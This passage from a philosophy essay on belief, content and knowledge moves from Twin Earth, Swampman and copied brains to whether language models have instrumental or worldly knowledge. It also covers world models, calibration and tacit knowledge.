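Surroundings can also affect what a belief is about. In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps consists of different molecules, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the two liquids. An Earthman called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth could have been alike in everything that went on in their heads, but Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's referred to XYZ. Putnam was writing about the meanings of words, and Tyler Burge and others extended the point to beliefs. The resulting view, called externalism about content, is that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history.

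(Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar and his double could not match molecule for molecule. They could still have the same functional organisation.)

If externalists are right, premise 1 is false as stated, because Oscar and his double have the same organisation and are in corresponding states but have different beliefs. A functionalist can repair the premise by extending a belief's causal role beyond the head to include the lakes and rivers that normally cause it. Alternatively, a functionalist can restrict the premise to what Oscar and his double have in common, perhaps the belief that the clear liquid around here is good to drink. Either version still applies to the silicon copy of the woman, because its thoughts about water come from someone who grew up with H₂O, and it wakes up among the same lakes and taps.

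### A brain that matches by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands beside it. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree's matter into his exact replica. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman recognises the friends, since it has never met them. He also denied that it means "house" when it makes that sound, since it never learned the word, and he did not see how it could have any thoughts at all.

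Ruth Millikan reached a similar conclusion in a 1984 book, from a theory of biological function. Even a heart too diseased to pump has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood and this helps explain why hearts still exist. She explains the content of beliefs in much the same way. Brains contain mechanisms that survived because they produced inner states that matched the world, and a belief is about whatever it has to match for the mechanism to do its job in the normal way. The belief itself can be new, like the woman's belief about bay 40. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, and the pattern still has the function of matching what the animal is sitting on. An accidental double has no ancestors, so for Millikan its states have no functions and are not beliefs.

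Millikan's account treats deliberate copying differently. On her account, one thing reproduces another in some respect if the two are alike in that respect because of a process that would have made the first different had the second been different. The scanner meets this condition because it would have given the copy a different state if the woman had parked in bay 12, whereas the lightning would have produced the same state.

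A copy does not always inherit the original's function. A plaster cast of a heart, for example, has the heart's shape but cannot pump blood. The copied parts must also be able to do what the original parts did, and be there because the original parts did it. We are assuming that the silicon copy can do what the brain does, and the engineers presumably chose to copy a brain because brains work. So there is a good case that the copy inherits the functions of the woman's states, although Millikan was not writing about silicon brains.

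Many philosophers think Davidson and Millikan set too strict a standard for belief, since Swampman's inner states would explain its behavior just as well as an ordinary person's beliefs explain that person's. On that view, a chance double of the woman believes the car is in bay 40. Someone who thinks justification depends only on a person's present mental state might even say the belief is as well justified as hers. But it would still be true only by an enormous coincidence, so whether or not the double has the belief, it doesn't know where the car is until it looks.

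### Instrumental knowledge

A language model isn't a copy of anyone, but its answers aren't accidental either. Engineers trained it to predict what people had written, and people wrote that Paris is the capital of France largely because it is. The model's answer can therefore trace back to the fact, much as a reader's can after consulting an atlas.

The route can also go wrong in the way Gettier described. If an event that Slocum and colleagues invented for their training documents had later happened by coincidence, the model would have been right about it but would not have known about it, just as Smith did not know about his own coins.

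Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge. "Instrumental knowledge" is knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. A language model's abilities include inferring the task from a prompt and giving a suitable answer across a wide range of subjects. "Worldly knowledge", the kind people usually have, depends on a world model, an inner representation that preserves the structure of real things and the causal relations among them, such as how objects push and support one another.

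Yildirim and Paul's main example is a pair of questions to GPT-4. They asked it ten times whether it was easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere was easier. A person who pictures the objects will give the same answer to both questions. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works better for common wordings than for rare ones.

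The first answer is a poor candidate for knowledge in the human sense, even though GPT-4 gave it reliably. GPT-4 might have answered that question wrong too if the phrases about balls and boxes had been distributed differently in the training text. "Paris is the capital of France" is a better candidate, since models give this answer in many wordings and languages and can use it to answer other questions.

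### Tools, causes and prediction

Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that language models lack even instrumental knowledge. They say that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not good at arithmetic; the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. In their view, a language model is also a tool that performs our tasks and has no knowledge of its own. They add that Yildirim and Paul misuse the word "instrumental". Psychologists use it for what animals learn from the results of their own actions, which is the opposite of passively picking up statistical patterns.

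Goddu and colleagues hold that people come to understand causes by acting and watching others act, and that no amount of prediction could give a system this understanding. For example, someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and then red light on a wall can predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the colours, or what would change them.

A language model can often combine two facts to answer a new question, which a map cannot do, and this weakens the comparison between them. Serving someone else's purposes does not rule out knowledge, since a guide dog works for its owner and still knows the way to the shop. Goddu and colleagues would answer that a dog also has purposes of its own, but that reply depends on the disputed claim that beliefs require such purposes.

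Goddu and colleagues make a good point about causes against a system that only watches lights. But text is full of reports of what happened when people did things, such as closing a valve or stopping a drug. A historian can know what caused a famine without ever having caused or prevented one. Developers also now train many models by letting them act and rewarding what works, which is closer to what Goddu and colleagues call instrumental learning.

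### Whether language models have world models

Yildirim and Paul expected language models to have only limited worldly knowledge in most realistic settings, but an experiment with the board game Othello led them to take seriously the possibility that they could have more. Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from randomly played games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of every disc from its activations. When they changed the board position encoded in the activations, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

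Yildirim and Paul were cautious about extending the result. The training data included more than a million examples of a very small world, and each square of the board had its own symbol, unlike most things people write about. Tests on ordinary language models had given weaker results. In one, similarities between colour words inside the models had a correlation of only about 0.2 with similarities between the colours people see.

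Later evidence is mixed. The swap of "spider" for "ant" inside Claude suggests that the model was using a representation of the animal to reach a fact about it. In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained models on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid turns almost every time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from one model's answers included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, so that the model had to find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

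A system can know individual facts without having a good model of the world they belong to. A commuter who has memorised a single route may get lost at the first diversion, but she still knows to turn left at the church. A good driver would have coped better with the closures. Without a good model, a system cannot reliably work out what would happen if the facts changed, which is much of what people want from someone who knows a city.

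The definition of instrumental knowledge therefore covers some cases that resemble human knowledge and others that barely do. An answer is much like what a person knows from reading when it holds up after the question is reworded, guides other answers, and can be traced back through the training text to the fact. The resemblance is slight when the answer depends on a familiar phrase, as the answer about the ball seems to have done.

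Lin notes that current models lack persistent online learning, which makes them resemble the woman whose brother moved her car. A model's weights don't change after training ends. If a country has since elected a new president, the model will name the old one unless someone puts newer information into the conversation or lets the model search for it.

### Reliability and calibration

How often a model is right also matters to a reliabilist. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen partly because earlier models got them wrong.

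| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

(The last column is calculated from the others.) The older model gave slightly more right answers but was far less trustworthy, because it guessed nearly every time. Its correct guesses were like the chatbot's promise that a package would arrive on Tuesday. Neither model was reliable on these questions, which were much harder than most questions users ask. Models that can search the web do far better on them.

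The generality problem arises again in practice, because the same model may be right almost every time about capital cities and wrong most of the time about the birthdays of minor officials. If we judge its reliability by the process of "answering factual questions", a model that is unreliable overall does not even know that Paris is the capital of France. That seems too harsh, since people who are hopeless at birthdays can still know capitals. If we judge it by the process of "answering this very question", a model that always gives the same lucky guess counts as perfectly reliable. The sensible standard lies in between, but there is no agreed way to find it.

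A model could narrow the problem by recognising when it is likely to be wrong. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, but less so after the later stage that made it a better assistant. Calibration alone is not knowledge, since someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but never knows how the coin will land. But if a well-calibrated model answered only when its confidence was very high, its answers would come from a reliable process, and a reliabilist would have good reason to count many of them as knowledge.

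### Knowing how

Much of what people know is what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, rather than a list of facts. He summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the turn she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone ride.

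In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) says that Polanyi thought people use such skills by attending *from* many clues *to* the whole they make up. A person recognises a face without being able to list the features she relied on, and if she looks at each feature separately, she loses sight of the face. Dreyfus argued that computers would never drive, because driving depends on skills that nobody can write out as instructions. Collins also doubted that they would drive in traffic, but he thought the obstacle was social. In his view, bodily skills could in principle be spelled out, unlike "collective" tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a society.

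Engineers train neural networks on examples, so cars can now drive themselves through traffic without anyone having written out every instruction. Lowney thinks these networks resemble tacit knowing in structure, because they combine many inputs into a result that none of the inputs contains, and their inner steps are hard to put into words. He still doubts that they know in Polanyi's full sense, because such a machine does not experience the clues as meaning anything to it. This further requirement is much closer to consciousness than to skill.

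Tacit knowledge is easier to copy than one might expect. Engineers who copy every neuron also copy the rule for cycling, without having to understand it or put it into words. The copy does need a suitable body to cycle. If its new legs were ten centimetres longer than the woman's, it would wobble at first and have to adjust more than she would in unfamiliar shoes.

Piccinini and Hetherington would treat riding a bicycle and knowing where the car is as more alike. They argue that knowing a fact is itself knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact, and use it to guide action when needed. On this account, the woman's knowledge that her car is in bay 40 is partly an ability to get to it, and the copy has that ability too if it can walk there or send somebody else.

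Unlike the cyclist, a language model can state Polanyi's rule but cannot ride, because it has no body. It does have an unspoken skill with language, and follows rules of grammar that linguists have never fully written down. It has also picked up some of what Collins called collective tacit knowledge. His example was telling when a writer has misspelled a word on purpose. He thought computers couldn't do this, but a chatbot asked to proofread a story now often can.
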